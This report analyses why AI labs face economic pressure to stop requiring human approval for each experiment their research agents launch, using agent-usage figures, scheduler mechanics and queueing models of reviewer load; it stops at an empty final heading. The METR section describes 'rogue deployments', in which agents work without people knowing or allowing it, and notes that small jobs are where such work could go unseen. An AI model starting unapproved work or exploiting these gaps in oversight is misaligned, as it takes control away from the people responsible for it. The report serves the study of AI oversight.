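# Economic pressure to let AI research agents launch experiments without human approval of each job

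## How experiments are launched at an AI lab and where a person can approve them

AI developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind improve their models largely by experiment. Researchers change something, such as the training data or the learning algorithm, then train or test a model with the change and compare the result with the previous one. The experiments run on clusters, large sets of specialised chips joined by fast networks. The chips are expensive, so a lab needs a way to share them.

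Until recently, a person wrote the code for each experiment and typed the command that started it. A growing part of both tasks is now done by research agents, which are AI systems that carry out research over many steps, such as writing code, launching runs and reading the results. An agent that can start experiments can also waste chips, train on the wrong data or start something nobody wanted. One safeguard is per-job approval, a rule that a person must agree to each job before it starts. A job is a single training run, model test or data-processing task on the cluster. Approving each job takes time, and more of it as agents multiply, which gives labs an economic reason to drop the rule and let agents use an allowance of compute as they choose. The strength of that reason depends on what happens between an idea and its result, and on which steps a person sees.

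### From question to result

The steps in this example experiment are standard, but the numbers are invented. A researcher suspects that a model would do better on unfamiliar mathematics problems if its training data contained fewer near-duplicates. The researcher, or an agent working for the researcher, writes a filter, trains one small model on the filtered data and another on the unfiltered data, and gives both the same test. Each training run uses 64 AI chips for ten hours, or 640 GPU-hours, where a GPU-hour is one chip used for one hour.

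To get the chips, the researcher submits a job to the scheduler, the software that divides a cluster among its users. The job is a short file that names the program to run, the number of chips, the maximum run time and the project whose allowance will cover it. The scheduler checks the job against a quota, which caps the chips or GPU-hours a user or project may use. It then queues the job with a priority, typically based on the importance managers have given the project and how much computing time the project has used lately. A training run usually needs all its chips at once, so a large job may wait until enough others have finished, while small jobs run on the chips that are free in the meantime. On many clusters, an urgent job can also interrupt a less urgent one, which resumes later from a saved copy of its progress.

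Someone or something has to watch the job while it runs, because a chip can die, a disk can fill up, or the error rate can stop falling. Agents are already fairly good at this monitoring. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents at OpenAI had a 79% success rate on these checks, but a 75% failure rate on complex code for inference, the running of finished models. At the end, someone judges whether the difference between the two test scores is real and decides what to try next.

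The scheduler's routine does not include human approval of the experiment. The quota check confirms only that the project has allowance left, so a job can pass even if its code is wrong or its idea is poor. Per-job approval would add a stop between submission and the queue. Slurm, an open-source scheduler common on research clusters, can already hold a job until somebody releases it, but finding someone to approve each job is difficult.

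In a lab without agents, this extra approval step hardly matters for small jobs, because a person who submits a job is in effect approving it. Most labs probably never needed a second approval for a run of a few hundred GPU-hours. When an agent submits the job, that first human approval is missing, even if the lab hasn't changed any rules.

### Why most jobs are small

Labs run many small experiments before a few large ones because the cost of training rises steeply with scale. A common rule of thumb for language models is

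C ≈ 6 × N × D,

where C is the number of arithmetic operations in training, N the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and D the number of tokens (fragments of words) in the training text. A model with a tenth of the parameters, trained on a tenth of the text, therefore costs about a hundredth as much. For the price of one full-size test a team can try a hundred ideas at the smaller size, and since most ideas fail, it is better that they fail cheaply. Small runs also finish sooner, and a team can afford to repeat them, which helps to separate a real improvement from luck.

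Some improvements shrink or vanish in larger models, so teams try the ones that pass early tests at several increasing model sizes before using them in an expensive run. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), an account of how agents have changed the company's research, describes much of the work as an effort to get a new improvement into one of its core models. Researchers design the improvement, write tests to judge it, build the infrastructure to try it at scale, catch bugs and unsafe behaviour during training, and integrate the successful ideas into a core training run. A failure at any step can delay the rest.

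The result is a funnel, with many small experiments and few large ones. Suppose, for illustration, that a team tries 1,000 ideas at 100 GPU-hours each, carries 50 of them to runs of 5,000 GPU-hours and five to runs of 100,000, and puts the most successful into one final run of 10 million. That makes 1,056 jobs and 10.85 million GPU-hours. The 1,050 jobs of 5,000 GPU-hours or less account for more than 99% of the jobs and about 3% of the compute. A person who must approve every job will therefore spend nearly all of that effort on experiments that use little of the compute. Real funnels will have other proportions, but they would have to look very different to change this conclusion.

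Requiring approval for small jobs is plainly a waste if the aim is to save chips. But if the aim is to stop an agent from doing damage, a job's size is a poor guide to whether it needs approval, because a job on a single chip can delete a dataset or send confidential files outside the lab.

### Where approval can sit

*Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), by the research organisation Epoch AI, sorts more than sixty tasks done at a frontier AI lab into six phases. It is modelled on O\*NET, a database that breaks about 1,000 American occupations into tasks. In the table, the first two columns follow Epoch AI, and the third is an interpretation of where a human decision could go.

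| Phase | What it covers | What a person could approve |
|---|---|---|
| Decide | What to work on, what to continue, where to allocate resources | The goal, the project or its compute budget |
| Design | Research ideas and engineering specifications | The plan of an experiment, before the code exists |
| Build | Code and datasets | The finished code, or the choice of data |
| Run | Training and test runs, hardware, serving of models | The single job, before it starts or while it runs |
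| Analyze | Experiments, models, deployment, outside work | The conclusion, before others build on it |
| Communicate | Findings, feedback, status, decisions | The next step, on the strength of a written report |

Epoch AI divides the Run phase into monitoring runs, keeping the hardware healthy and serving models reliably. It does not list launching a job separately, which is understandable because for a human researcher launching is a brief clerical step between building an experiment and monitoring it. The step merits separate attention only when an AI agent launches the job.

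The taxonomy also rates automation on a scale from 0, where AI adds nothing to a task, to 5, where it does the whole task with little or no human involvement. At level 4, the AI completes most of the task from a general request, while a human supervises, corrects its course and approves the output. The top two levels therefore differ largely in whether a human approves the work. A lab that lets agents launch jobs without approval has moved that task from 4 to 5, though its tasks in the Decide phase may remain much lower on the scale. Epoch AI treats some of those tasks as matters of taste, such as deciding whether to scale up a particular recipe for the later stages of training, and it tried to list them separately because people disagree about how soon AI will handle them. The ratings are the staff's own judgements, and Epoch AI calls them quite subjective.

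### Goal, project, budget, job

Human control over an agent's experiments can be divided into four levels of approval. In the example of the duplicate problems, a person can approve the research goal (a model that is better at mathematics), the project (finding out whether cleaner data helps), a budget (say, 20,000 GPU-hours over the next two weeks), or a single job (one run of 640 GPU-hours with specified code and data).

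At those hypothetical sizes, the budget covers about 31 jobs, so a person makes one decision instead of about 31. This makes approving a budget attractive, and more so as the number of jobs grows.

People who approve budgets instead of individual jobs make fewer decisions, but they also know less about what they are approving. Before approving a single job, a person can read the finished code and see which dataset it uses. Most of the jobs covered by a budget do not exist yet when a person approves it, because the agent writes each one after reading the results of the last. Approving a budget is therefore closer to deciding to trust the agent, up to a limit, than to deciding on any particular experiment. If the agent completely misunderstands the project, the limit keeps the lab from losing more than 20,000 GPU-hours, but it does not protect against harms other than wasted compute.

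Approving a budget and approving individual jobs serve different purposes. The person who sets a budget has to think about the whole line of work and which other projects want the same chips, so the higher levels are probably a better place to judge whether the research is worth doing. A person who looks at job 17 of 31 sees a settings file much like the previous sixteen and has little basis for refusing it. However, only at the job level is there anything definite to inspect when judging whether a particular program is safe to run. A lab can also combine the levels, for example by setting a budget for small jobs and requiring a person's approval for any job above a certain size.

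Under the change this report considers, people would no longer approve each job, but they would still approve the budget, the project and the goal. A lab that made this change could still accurately say that people direct its research.

### What labs disclose

OpenAI made a similar statement in September 2026, writing that people still choose its research priorities, pick the ideas and findings worth following up, and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system. In terms of the four levels, the priorities are goals, the choice of ideas is a choice of projects, and a decision to scale up is a decision about a budget or one very large job. The statement does not cover the small jobs at the wide end of the funnel, so it would be true whether a person approved all of them or none. Udinmwen reports that the company repeated in November that "humans are still central to AI development".

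OpenAI's limited data on its agents are consistent with the claim. When the company sorted its agents' output by Epoch AI's phases, high-level planning made up a minimal fraction, while technical help and the monitoring of runs had grown notably since January. Over roughly the first half of 2026, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a human four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention. But correcting an agent is different from approving its jobs, and a researcher may well correct an agent several times a day without ever approving a job.

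The evidence that people decide case by case is firmer for the very largest jobs. In August 2026, eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* reported that OpenAI had paused its largest planned run of frontier reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for success. The following month, OpenAI argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that structured safety documentation should be required before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues, and said it was working on a framework to codify the practice. This is the nearest thing to a published rule on approving runs, but it states what should happen and covers only the largest runs.

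OpenAI has also published an example of a control that applies at a level between the project and the job. In August it restricted Astra, one of its latest models, to research environments with higher security. Over the next week, the chips allocated to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by a further 59.2%. Allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, which made up about 85% of the drop. OpenAI takes this as a sign that researchers found other uses for the compute. Per-job approval that covered only some kinds of job would probably have a similar effect, with some work shifting to jobs that don't need approval.

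The best outside evidence comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems for dangerous capabilities. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes how Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models and to non-public information about how they use them. Its Frontier Risk Report, published in May, covers February and March 2026. According to a summary by the law firm Akerman, agents at these companies worked with permissions and oversight comparable to those of a human employee. METR saw no strict, universal limits on agents' permissions or mandatory human review at any of the four, though one company gave its agents separate login credentials with tailored limits. Wiblin notes in a video on the report that agents usually share employees' normal tools, which include ways to start cloud jobs.

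In a related METR survey of people who work with frontier agents, about 40% said they let agents execute any command without restriction when the stakes were low. Submitting a job is one such command, so these users presumably no longer approve each job, at least for work they consider minor.

The finding about the four companies is narrow because it is worded in terms of "strict", "universal" and "mandatory". A company in which one team reviews every job and another reviews none would fit the description. The finding is also some months old, and it may no longer hold for OpenAI, which eWeek reported in August was tightening permissions across its research systems.

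METR's main concern was "rogue deployments", in which agents keep working without people knowing about it or having allowed it. It concluded that agents could plausibly have started a very small one and might have had reason to, but that an active investigation would have uncovered a large one. Unapproved work is therefore most likely to go unnoticed in small jobs, for which individual approval is also hardest to justify on cost.

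All of this depends on what companies choose to reveal. Secure AI Now's *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving* notes that no US federal framework requires them to submit to independent assessment of internal risks, so METR's access was by invitation. A year earlier, *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) described a significant information gap about how labs use their own systems and recommended written policies on who may use the most advanced ones and under what conditions. METR's work has narrowed the gap somewhat, but no lab is known to publish its job-approval rules: how large a job must be before a person looks at it, who that person is, what happens when nobody replies, or whether an agent submits jobs under its own name or its user's. Any estimate of how many approvals a lab handles in a day therefore has to assume these rules.

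## How many agents and experiments there are for each human researcher

Labs do not publish their approval rules, but two have begun to publish how much work their agents do. OpenAI released measurements in September and November 2026, and Anthropic released an index in September. The companies measure different things, and neither set out to count the jobs a person might have to approve. Still, their figures give a rough idea of how many agents now work for each researcher and how often those agents work without help.

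### Running time

OpenAI measures agent use in agent-workdays, each equal to eight hours of running time, whether by one agent or several. OpenAI reported that before June 2026, the total running time of agents in its research organisation was still below total human labour. By mid-August, it had reached 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), a summary of the company's November report, gives an October average of 5.7 agent-workdays per researcher per day and describes this as an elevenfold increase. That implies a starting point of about half an agent-workday, or four hours, per researcher per day, which is consistent with OpenAI's account of the months before June.

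eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* puts the August figure at 24.8 agent-hours per human workday, which is about one agent running day and night for each researcher, or three running during office hours. The October figure comes to 45.6 hours, or nearly two agents running day and night. Whether agents run day and night or mainly during office hours matters for approval, because an agent working overnight may be ready to start a job when nobody is there to approve it.

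The August figure divides all agent running time by all human labour, while the October figure divides it by the number of researchers and the number of days. The two are equivalent if both cover the same people and each researcher works eight hours on every day counted. The table converts them to agent-workdays per researcher per working day under that assumption and under three invented alternatives: a ten-hour day, idle weekends and a missing fifth of staff. The alternatives show how much the difference in denominators could matter.

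| Assumption | August | October | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers work eight hours on every day counted | 3.1 | 5.7 | 1.8 times |
| Researchers work ten hours a day, and the August figure counts all ten | 3.9 | 5.7 | 1.5 times |
| The October average includes weekends, when only agents work | 3.1 | 8.0 | 2.6 times |
| The October average leaves out a fifth of staff, who hardly use agents | 3.1 | 4.6 | 1.5 times |

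The first row gives the most natural reading, which implies that running time per researcher was doubling about every ten weeks. Even the rows with the least growth show a rise of about 50% in roughly two months, so the changed wording alone is very unlikely to explain the growth.

There are two more reasons for some caution about the exact numbers. In its September post, OpenAI counts everyone in its research organisation as a "researcher", including people who build infrastructure or manage projects, so the August average includes people who may never run an experiment. OpenAI also says its metrics cover most agent use but not all, because the tools change so quickly. The true totals are probably higher, but if OpenAI has since improved its coverage, some of the apparent growth would come from better counting.

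Researchers also differ widely in how much they use agents. In August the researcher at the 90th percentile used roughly twelve times as much agent computation, by value, as the median researcher. If running time is anywhere near as uneven, most researchers had well under the average of 3.1 agent-workdays a day and a few had many more. A rule that sent each approval request to whoever started the agent would then send most requests to a small group, who would presumably also gain the most from removing the rule.

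### Agents running at once

In October, more than two thirds of OpenAI's researchers averaged a daily peak of at least four agents running at once. A peak may last only a few minutes, so this figure doesn't measure how much of the day researchers run agents in parallel. Four agents running through an eight-hour day would produce only four agent-workdays, but the average was 5.7, so some researchers must run considerably more than four agents or leave them running after going home.

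In its September post, OpenAI included subagents (agents started by other agents) in its daily peaks. If the October figure follows the same method, a researcher who starts one agent that then starts three more counts as running four. Subagents complicate per-job approval because the researcher may not know that one exists until it asks for permission to train something. To judge the request, the researcher would first have to find out how it relates to the original task.

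### Experiments per experimenter

More agents need not mean more experiments, since an agent can spend its time fixing code or reading results. OpenAI provides less detailed evidence on experiments than on running time. It reports that the number of experiments per active experimenter rose through 2026 and in August was the highest since the company began tracking it in January 2025, but it does not give the figure in the text of the post.

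"Active experimenter" is a narrower category than "researcher" and presumably means someone who ran at least one experiment in the period. If agents have made it easy for people who never ran experiments to run one or two, those newcomers add to the total number of experiments but lower the average per active experimenter, so the total may have grown faster than the average.

OpenAI notes that the rise is correlated with the adoption of Codex, its coding agent, but also that its available compute has grown significantly since 2025. Either could produce more experiments, because

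number of experiments = GPU-hours spent on experiments ÷ average GPU-hours per experiment.

A team with a million GPU-hours a month can run 1,000 experiments that average 1,000 GPU-hours each. If the lab doubles the team's compute, the team can run 2,000 of the same size, with or without agents, provided it has the staff to prepare them. Agents can also raise the number without new chips, by making small experiments so easy to prepare that the average size falls. OpenAI's data do not separate the effect of more compute from that of smaller experiments.

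The same equation means that the number of jobs cannot grow as freely as the number of agents. Agent running time at OpenAI grew elevenfold, but the company's compute probably did not. If compute grew more slowly, there is now less of it per agent-workday, so agents must be launching fewer or smaller jobs per workday, or using compute that would otherwise have gone elsewhere. Approval requests therefore need not have grown elevenfold, though they could have grown nearly that much if agents are mainly launching smaller jobs.

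Experiments per person peaked in August, even though OpenAI had stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks, until August 6, and its restrictions on Astra began the next day. Researchers may have run more small experiments on older models, which would fit the shift of compute away from Astra, but the published figures don't show whether they did.

Each experimenter now runs more experiments, but fewer colleagues seem to see them. Several teams at OpenAI have held office hours where researchers could get help with experiments that had gone wrong. Attendance declined in 2026, and one team has stopped holding sessions. Posts to one of the main internal technical support channels have also fallen, and OpenAI knows of no other human-run channel where people now ask these questions instead. Colleagues report that agents are very good at this troubleshooting. At the office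 hours, a second person looked at some of the jobs, though not to approve them, and that now happens less.

### How often agents finish without help

Of the delegated tasks that would take a human two to four hours, OpenAI's agents completed 23% without human intervention in March and 46% in October. For tasks that would take a human four to eight hours, The Rundown AI reports a rise from 13% to 35%. Udinmwen reported a higher success rate, 79%, for checks of training runs. Checking a run comes directly after launching it, so a lab whose agents check runs well has less need to keep a researcher nearby, although about one check in five still fails at that rate.

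These percentages apply to tasks that researchers chose to delegate, and the mix of tasks changed between March and October. A change in the mix can substantially change the success rate even if agents don't improve. Suppose agents succeed at 60% of debugging tasks and 10% of design tasks. If debugging grows from a quarter of delegated tasks to three quarters, with design making up the rest, the overall rate rises from 22.5% to 47.5%, almost exactly the rise that OpenAI reported for the shorter tasks. Such a large shift in seven months seems unlikely, and in September OpenAI also said researchers were delegating more high-level work, which would tend to lower the rate. Better models therefore probably explain a good part of the rise, but nobody outside the company can say how much.

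OpenAI's method also favours tasks with clear outcomes. For the September figures, an AI classifier judged whether each task had succeeded, and difficulty was based on an estimate of how long a human would need. The company left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. Repairing a script is easy to include because the script then either runs or fails. A decision to drop a line of research would mostly be excluded, because it may be unclear for months whether the agent was right.

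OpenAI found earlier that more than half of successful four-to-eight-hour tasks involved human intervention, which helps to interpret the lower rates. This means the overall success rate was more than double the rate without help. For March, when the rate without help was 13%, this suggests that agents and people together completed over 26% of such tasks. The calculation is approximate because it assumes that the September and November reports classify tasks in the same way.

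When people intervene, they also see what the agent is doing. As agents finish more tasks alone, people intervene less often, and a lab can lose this informal check on its experiments without anyone deciding to remove it. But the success rate does not measure how many jobs went unseen, because an agent may launch several training runs before failing at a task, or succeed without launching any.

People still supply much of the thinking behind the experiments. OpenAI's interviewees criticised agents' research judgement and complained of "AI slop". They credited humans with the sampled ideas behind the model GPT-6 Astra, but said Codex had helped generate key insights for the pretraining of its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra (pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text). This affects approval because researchers can quickly approve experiments that were their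 own idea, since they already know why those are worth running, but have to understand an agent's idea before they can approve it.

### Work led by Claude

Anthropic tries to measure what share of its research AI performs, which is different from how long agents run or how often they succeed at delegated tasks. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* presents this share as one of three measurements for the public to follow, along with how well people oversee agents' actions and how the company allocates compute. By the first measure, Claude, Anthropic's AI model, led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February.

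In *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026), Claude "leads" a task if it completes most of it from a broad prompt under human supervision. This is close to level 4 on Epoch AI's scale. Anthropic could therefore reach 26% whether it required a person's approval for every job or for none.

In one of Anthropic's examples, Claude diagnosed a broken pipeline, repaired it, tested the repair and then asked an engineer whether to deploy it. The engineer decided only after the tests, and presumably any jobs they required, had run. This seems sensible for a repair, because the test results are most of what the engineer needs to decide. But under the same arrangement, a person would review an experiment only after it had used the compute.

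The index weights each task by how long it would take a person. If a team's work for the week would take people 100 hours, the index is 26% whether Claude leads two tasks of 13 hours each or 26 tasks of one hour each, though the second case could easily involve many more jobs. Launching a job takes a person perhaps a minute, so a lab could hand every launch to its agents and the index would hardly change.

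Claude also supplied some of the ratings behind the index. A model may overrate work done by a model, or misjudge how much a person contributed outside the conversation it can see. If Anthropic used a newer version of Claude to rate the later months, part of the change in the index could come from the change of rater. OpenAI's use of an AI classifier raises a similar problem. Still, rating errors probably don't explain most of a rise as large as this one, from under 1% to 26%. Anthropic plans to embed outside evaluators, give them access comparable to that of its internal risk teams, and have them monitor metrics such as this one.

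OpenAI's 46% and Anthropic's 26% don't show that OpenAI is further ahead, because OpenAI's figure is a share of the tasks that researchers delegated and Anthropic's is a share of all research and development work. If researchers at a lab delegated half of their work, measured in human hours, and agents completed 46% of that half without help, agents would have done 23% of the total, so both figures could describe the same lab.

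### From running time to jobs

Fortune (2026) quoted the figure of 3.1 agent-workdays among "striking details" of how AI is accelerating OpenAI's research. eWeek objected that OpenAI has not shown that 3.1 times the running time produces 3.1 times the scientific output, so the figure may not be equivalent to three extra researchers for every human one. OpenAI expects overall progress to lag behind these metrics because the tasks hardest to automate will take up more of researchers' effort and slow the rest. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) measured a much smaller effect, with benchmarks improving at 1.9 times their historical rate.

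OpenAI's November report lists agent use among the inputs to research and experiments among the outputs. But whoever approves jobs has to review each experiment whether or not it teaches the lab anything, so a low return on agents' time would not by itself reduce that work.

Neither company has published how many jobs an agent launches per agent-workday, which an approver would need to know. The number must vary greatly with the task. An agent that watches a ten-hour training run may launch no jobs, but it adds 1.25 agent-workdays to the total if its clock runs throughout. An agent that tries fifty settings of a learning algorithm can submit fifty jobs within a minute. A single experiment can also require several jobs. The test of the duplicate filter described earlier took four: two training runs and two model tests.

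The number of jobs a group must approve depends heavily on how many jobs agents launch per agent-workday, which is unknown. At October's 5.7 agent-workdays per researcher, a group of twenty researchers has 114 agent-workdays a day. If agents launch one job every five agent-workdays, the group has about 23 jobs a day to approve, roughly one per person. At one job per agent-workday, it has 114, and at five jobs per agent-workday, it has 570. The published figures above don't include how many jobs start without a person's approval.

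## Why approval requests pile up as agents multiply

It is still possible to work out how much time people would need to approve every job. The answer depends on three quantities: k, the agent-workdays per researcher per day; j, the number of jobs an agent launches per agent-workday; and r, the minutes a person takes to review one job. If every job needs approval and researchers review the jobs of their own agents, approval takes

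k × j × r

minutes of each researcher's day.

### When the working day runs out

Only k has a published value. The Rundown AI reported that it averaged 5.7 at OpenAI in October. This example assumes that an agent launches four jobs per agent-workday, or one for every two hours of running time, and that each review takes ten minutes, perhaps enough to read a short code change and check which data the job will use. Approval would then take 5.7 × 4 × 10 = 228 minutes, or 3.8 hours of an eight-hour day. Each further agent-workday would add 40 minutes, so at k = 12 approval would take all eight hours.

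That limit is only about twice the October figure. If running time per researcher keeps doubling every ten weeks, as it seems to have done between August and October, the average researcher at OpenAI will reach the limit around the end of 2026. But this forecast rests on only two data points, and limited compute could delay that date by restricting the number of jobs.

In general, the limit is 480 ÷ (j × r) agent-workdays per researcher per day. The table shows the limit under other assumptions.

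| Jobs per agent-workday | 2 minutes per review | 10 minutes per review | 30 minutes per review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 240 | 48 | 16 |
| 4 | 60 | 12 | 4 |
| 20 | 12 | 2.4 | 0.8 |

Halving the review time changes the limit as much as halving the number of jobs does. At October's running time, a researcher could keep up only if each agent-workday required no more than 84 minutes of review. Two minutes may be enough to review a job that repeats an earlier one with a single setting changed, but it is hardly enough for new code. The number of jobs also depends on the task, so the limit probably varies a good deal between teams in the same lab.

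Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a project in which agents studied an open problem in AI safety, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one, and designed every experiment themselves. They ran for a total of 800 hours, or 100 agent-workdays. Under the assumptions above, a person would have needed 4,000 minutes, or more than eight working days, to approve their jobs. Two human researchers had spent about a week on the same problem and got much weaker results than the agents. Approving the agents' jobs would therefore have taken nearly as much labour as the researchers' attempt.

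Anthropic also says that writing code and running experiments now take almost no human time. If so, a ten-minute review could easily be most of the human work in a small experiment.

The calculation so far assumes one review per job, but some jobs need more. If reviewers send back one request in five and the agent resubmits until it gets approval, each job takes 1.25 reviews on average and the limit falls from 12 to 9.6. Approved jobs can also create work later. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, model people who check AI output and must also correct the errors they miss. In their illustrative case, a check takes 30 minutes and 15% of tasks come back for correction, which raises the average human time per task to 51 minutes. If approving jobs led to proportionally as much extra work, a ten-minute review would take 17 minutes in total and the limit would be about 7.

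### How delay grows before the limit

A researcher with 11 agent-workdays a day could in theory approve everything and have 40 minutes to spare. In practice, a request would take about two hours on average to get approved, because requests don't arrive at even intervals. Sometimes the researcher has nothing to review and can't save that time for later. At other times three requests arrive together and two have to wait.

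Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, has a simple model for this. There is one reviewer. Requests arrive at random, independently of each other, at an average rate of λ per hour. Review times also vary at random, with many short reviews and a few long ones, and a reviewer who is never idle completes μ reviews per hour on average. The mean time from request to decision, including the review itself, is then

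W = 1 ÷ (μ − λ) hours.

The ratio λ/μ is the utilisation, the share of the reviewer's available time that incoming requests take up. With ten-minute reviews, μ is 6 per hour. At 50% utilisation, three requests arrive per hour and the mean time to a decision is 20 minutes. At 90% it is 100 minutes, and at 99% it is nearly 17 hours. Going from 90% to 99% lets the reviewer handle 10% more requests but makes the mean time to a decision ten times as long. At 100% and above, the queue grows without limit, so the model has no stable average.

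Reviewer utilisation reaches 50% at 6 agent-workdays per researcher, slightly above the October average, and 90% at 10.8. To keep the average wait for a decision to an hour or less, a lab would have to stop at 10 agent-workdays per researcher, well before the reviewer ran out of time.

Even if the average wait were an hour, many requests would wait much longer, which matters if requests expire. *SARC* (2026), a proposed design for controlling AI agents while they run, treats human approval requests as this kind of queue, with several reviewers. It requires the system to refuse an action if no reviewer answers before a deadline. With a single reviewer and a one-hour deadline, about 5% of requests would miss the deadline at 50% utilisation and about 55% at 90%. The real shares would be somewhat lower, because expired requests leave the queue and shorten the wait for the rest.

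Delay also depends on how much review times vary. In Bartolucci and Vivo's version of the model, the mean wait before a review begins is

(u ÷ (1 − u)) × ((1 + c²) ÷ 2) × m,

where u is the utilisation, m the mean review time and c² the variance of review times divided by the square of their mean. The simple model above has c² = 1. If every review took exactly ten minutes, c² would be 0, and at 90% utilisation the mean time to a decision would fall from 100 minutes to 55. Now suppose nine reviews in ten take 5 minutes and the tenth takes 55. The mean is still ten minutes, but the time to a decision rises to 156 minutes, because the easy jobs have to wait behind the hard ones. A lab that measured only the average review time would miss this entirely.

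Past the limit, the backlog matters more than the average wait. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), which proposes rules for institutions that have to review AI-generated submissions, tracks it from one period to the next:

next backlog = current backlog + new review work − capacity,

or zero if the result would be negative. At 13 agent-workdays, 520 minutes of review work arrive each day and the reviewer can do 480, so the backlog grows by 40 minutes a day. After twenty working days it stands at 800 minutes, and a new request has to wait while the reviewer works for more than a day and a half on earlier ones.

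The queue keeps growing only if agents submit new jobs while their earlier requests wait. If each agent stops at its first unanswered request, the queue levels off and agents sit idle. Either way, the reviewer can approve at most 48 jobs a day.

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends setting a maximum sustainable load for each reviewer and, when requests exceed it, slowing the system down, pausing low-priority agents or adding reviewers. *Flow-by-Flow* would cap the work that enters the queue and send excess submissions through a separate route, although a second queue forms if that route is also too slow. Without a cap, reviewers may clear the queue by reading less. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) found that in open-source AI projects, the median regular contributor's code output rose 183%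 between early 2024 and mid-2026, while human review comments per line roughly halved.

### Other work, bursts and nights

The simple model is too optimistic in several ways, most obviously because it has researchers reviewing jobs for eight hours a day, which leaves no time for research. With four hours a day for reviews, the limit falls from 12 agent-workdays to 6, and October's 5.7 means 95% utilisation. If the reviewer spreads those four hours evenly over the day, a decision takes 6 hours 40 minutes of working time on average. With one hour a day, the limit is 1.5 agent-workdays, which the average at OpenAI had passed by August.

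If agents submit jobs seven days a week and people review them only on weekdays, the limit also falls, to about 8.6 agent-workdays, even for a researcher who does nothing but review.

Agents often submit jobs in bursts. An agent that wants to compare ten settings, for example, will usually submit ten jobs at once. If bursts of b jobs arrive at random times, the mean time to a decision is (b + 1) ÷ 2 times as long as for single requests at the same utilisation. Bursts of ten therefore multiply the mean by 5.5, which raises it from 20 minutes to 110 at 50% utilisation. Bursts don't change the reviewer's capacity, but they cause long delays even when the reviewer is idle half the time.

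Requests also pile up overnight. If agents run around the clock and launch jobs at a steady rate, two thirds of their requests arrive during the sixteen hours when the reviewer is away. At October's running time, with four jobs per agent-workday, the reviewer finds about fifteen requests in the morning and needs about three hours to clear them while new ones come in. A request made overnight waits about nine hours on average, even though reviews take less than half of the reviewer's day. Faster reviewing would hardly help, because about eight of those nine hours pass before the reviewer arrives.

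### Pooling and hiring reviewers

A lab can shorten these delays by pooling reviewers, so that they share one queue and each request goes to whoever is free. The table compares one reviewer with a pool of ten, again with ten-minute reviews and random arrivals. The pool receives ten times as many requests, so utilisation is the same.

| Utilisation | One reviewer | Ten reviewers sharing a queue |
|---|---|---|
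| 50% | 20 minutes | 10 minutes |
| 80% | 50 minutes | 12 minutes |
| 90% | 100 minutes | 17 minutes |
| 99% | 16 hours 40 minutes | 1 hour 46 minutes |

Pooling reviewers shortens waits because one reviewer is unlikely to sit idle while another has a long queue. A pooled group can remain workable at 90% utilisation, a level at which separate queues would already cause serious delays. If the reviewers are in several time zones, pooling could also remove most of the overnight wait.

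But pooling adds no review time, so the average limit stays at 12. It mainly helps the researchers who use agents most, because their colleagues can review some of their jobs. In June 2026, the heaviest 1% of daily Codex users at OpenAI regularly ran it for more than 60 hours a day, or 7.5 agent-workdays, while the research organisation averaged about one or less. In a hypothetical group of ten researchers with October's average of 5.7, two might run 20 agent-workdays each and the other eight run the remaining 17 between them. The two heaviest users would each need more than 13 hours a day to review their own agents' jobs, but if all ten shared the queue, each would spend 3.8 hours.

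But those colleagues would have to review jobs from projects they don't know. If that raises the review time from 10 minutes to 15, the limit falls from 12 to 8. Pooling therefore suits groups whose members work on closely related experiments, and might well do more harm than good for a whole lab.

Hiring raises the limit only in direct proportion to the number of reviewers, so the lab needs twice as many reviewers each time agent use doubles. At October's running time, a group of twenty researchers would produce 4,560 minutes of review work a day, or nine and a half people's full working time. Twelve full-time reviewers could handle it at about 80% utilisation, with very short waits if they shared a queue. If running time and jobs both doubled in ten weeks, the group would need 24 reviewers, and ten weeks after that 48, more than two for every researcher.

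New reviewers also need to understand the work. Bartolucci and Vivo note that a few senior or specialised people often limit capacity, so headcount overstates it. Bodkin and colleagues consider a related role, auditors who would question researchers about AI-assisted work, and expect them to need onboarding like that of new technical staff. If onboarding took ten weeks, agent use could double before a new reviewer approved any jobs.

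Labs may handle approval requests the way Anthropic has handled code review. The typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, so people would need about eight times as many hours to read all of it as carefully as before. According to ITPro's *Anthropic says ‘code review has become a bottleneck’*, the company responded with a tool in which several agents look for bugs. Approving jobs is different from reviewing code, but the hours needed also grow with the volume of work, and a lab that automated code review to avoid that growth will probably not hire many more people to approve small experiments.

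*SARC* suggests reducing the number of requests, and argues that under heavy load halving them can help more than adding staff. Halving requests does exactly as much as doubling the number of reviewers to keep the load within their capacity, but it can be slightly worse for delay. At 90% utilisation, halving the requests cuts a single reviewer's mean time to a decision to 18 minutes, while adding a second reviewer to the queue cuts it to about 13. The advantage of halving requests is mostly cost, since doubling a pool of ten reviewers would take ten new people.

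*SARC* aims to reduce requests by telling agents the rules in advance, so that they propose fewer actions that need human review. That works well when only unusual actions need approval. When every job needs approval, agents can avoid only the requests that reviewers would have sent back. If reviewers would send back one in five, avoiding those requests raises the limit from 9.6 back to 12.

### Approving jobs in batches

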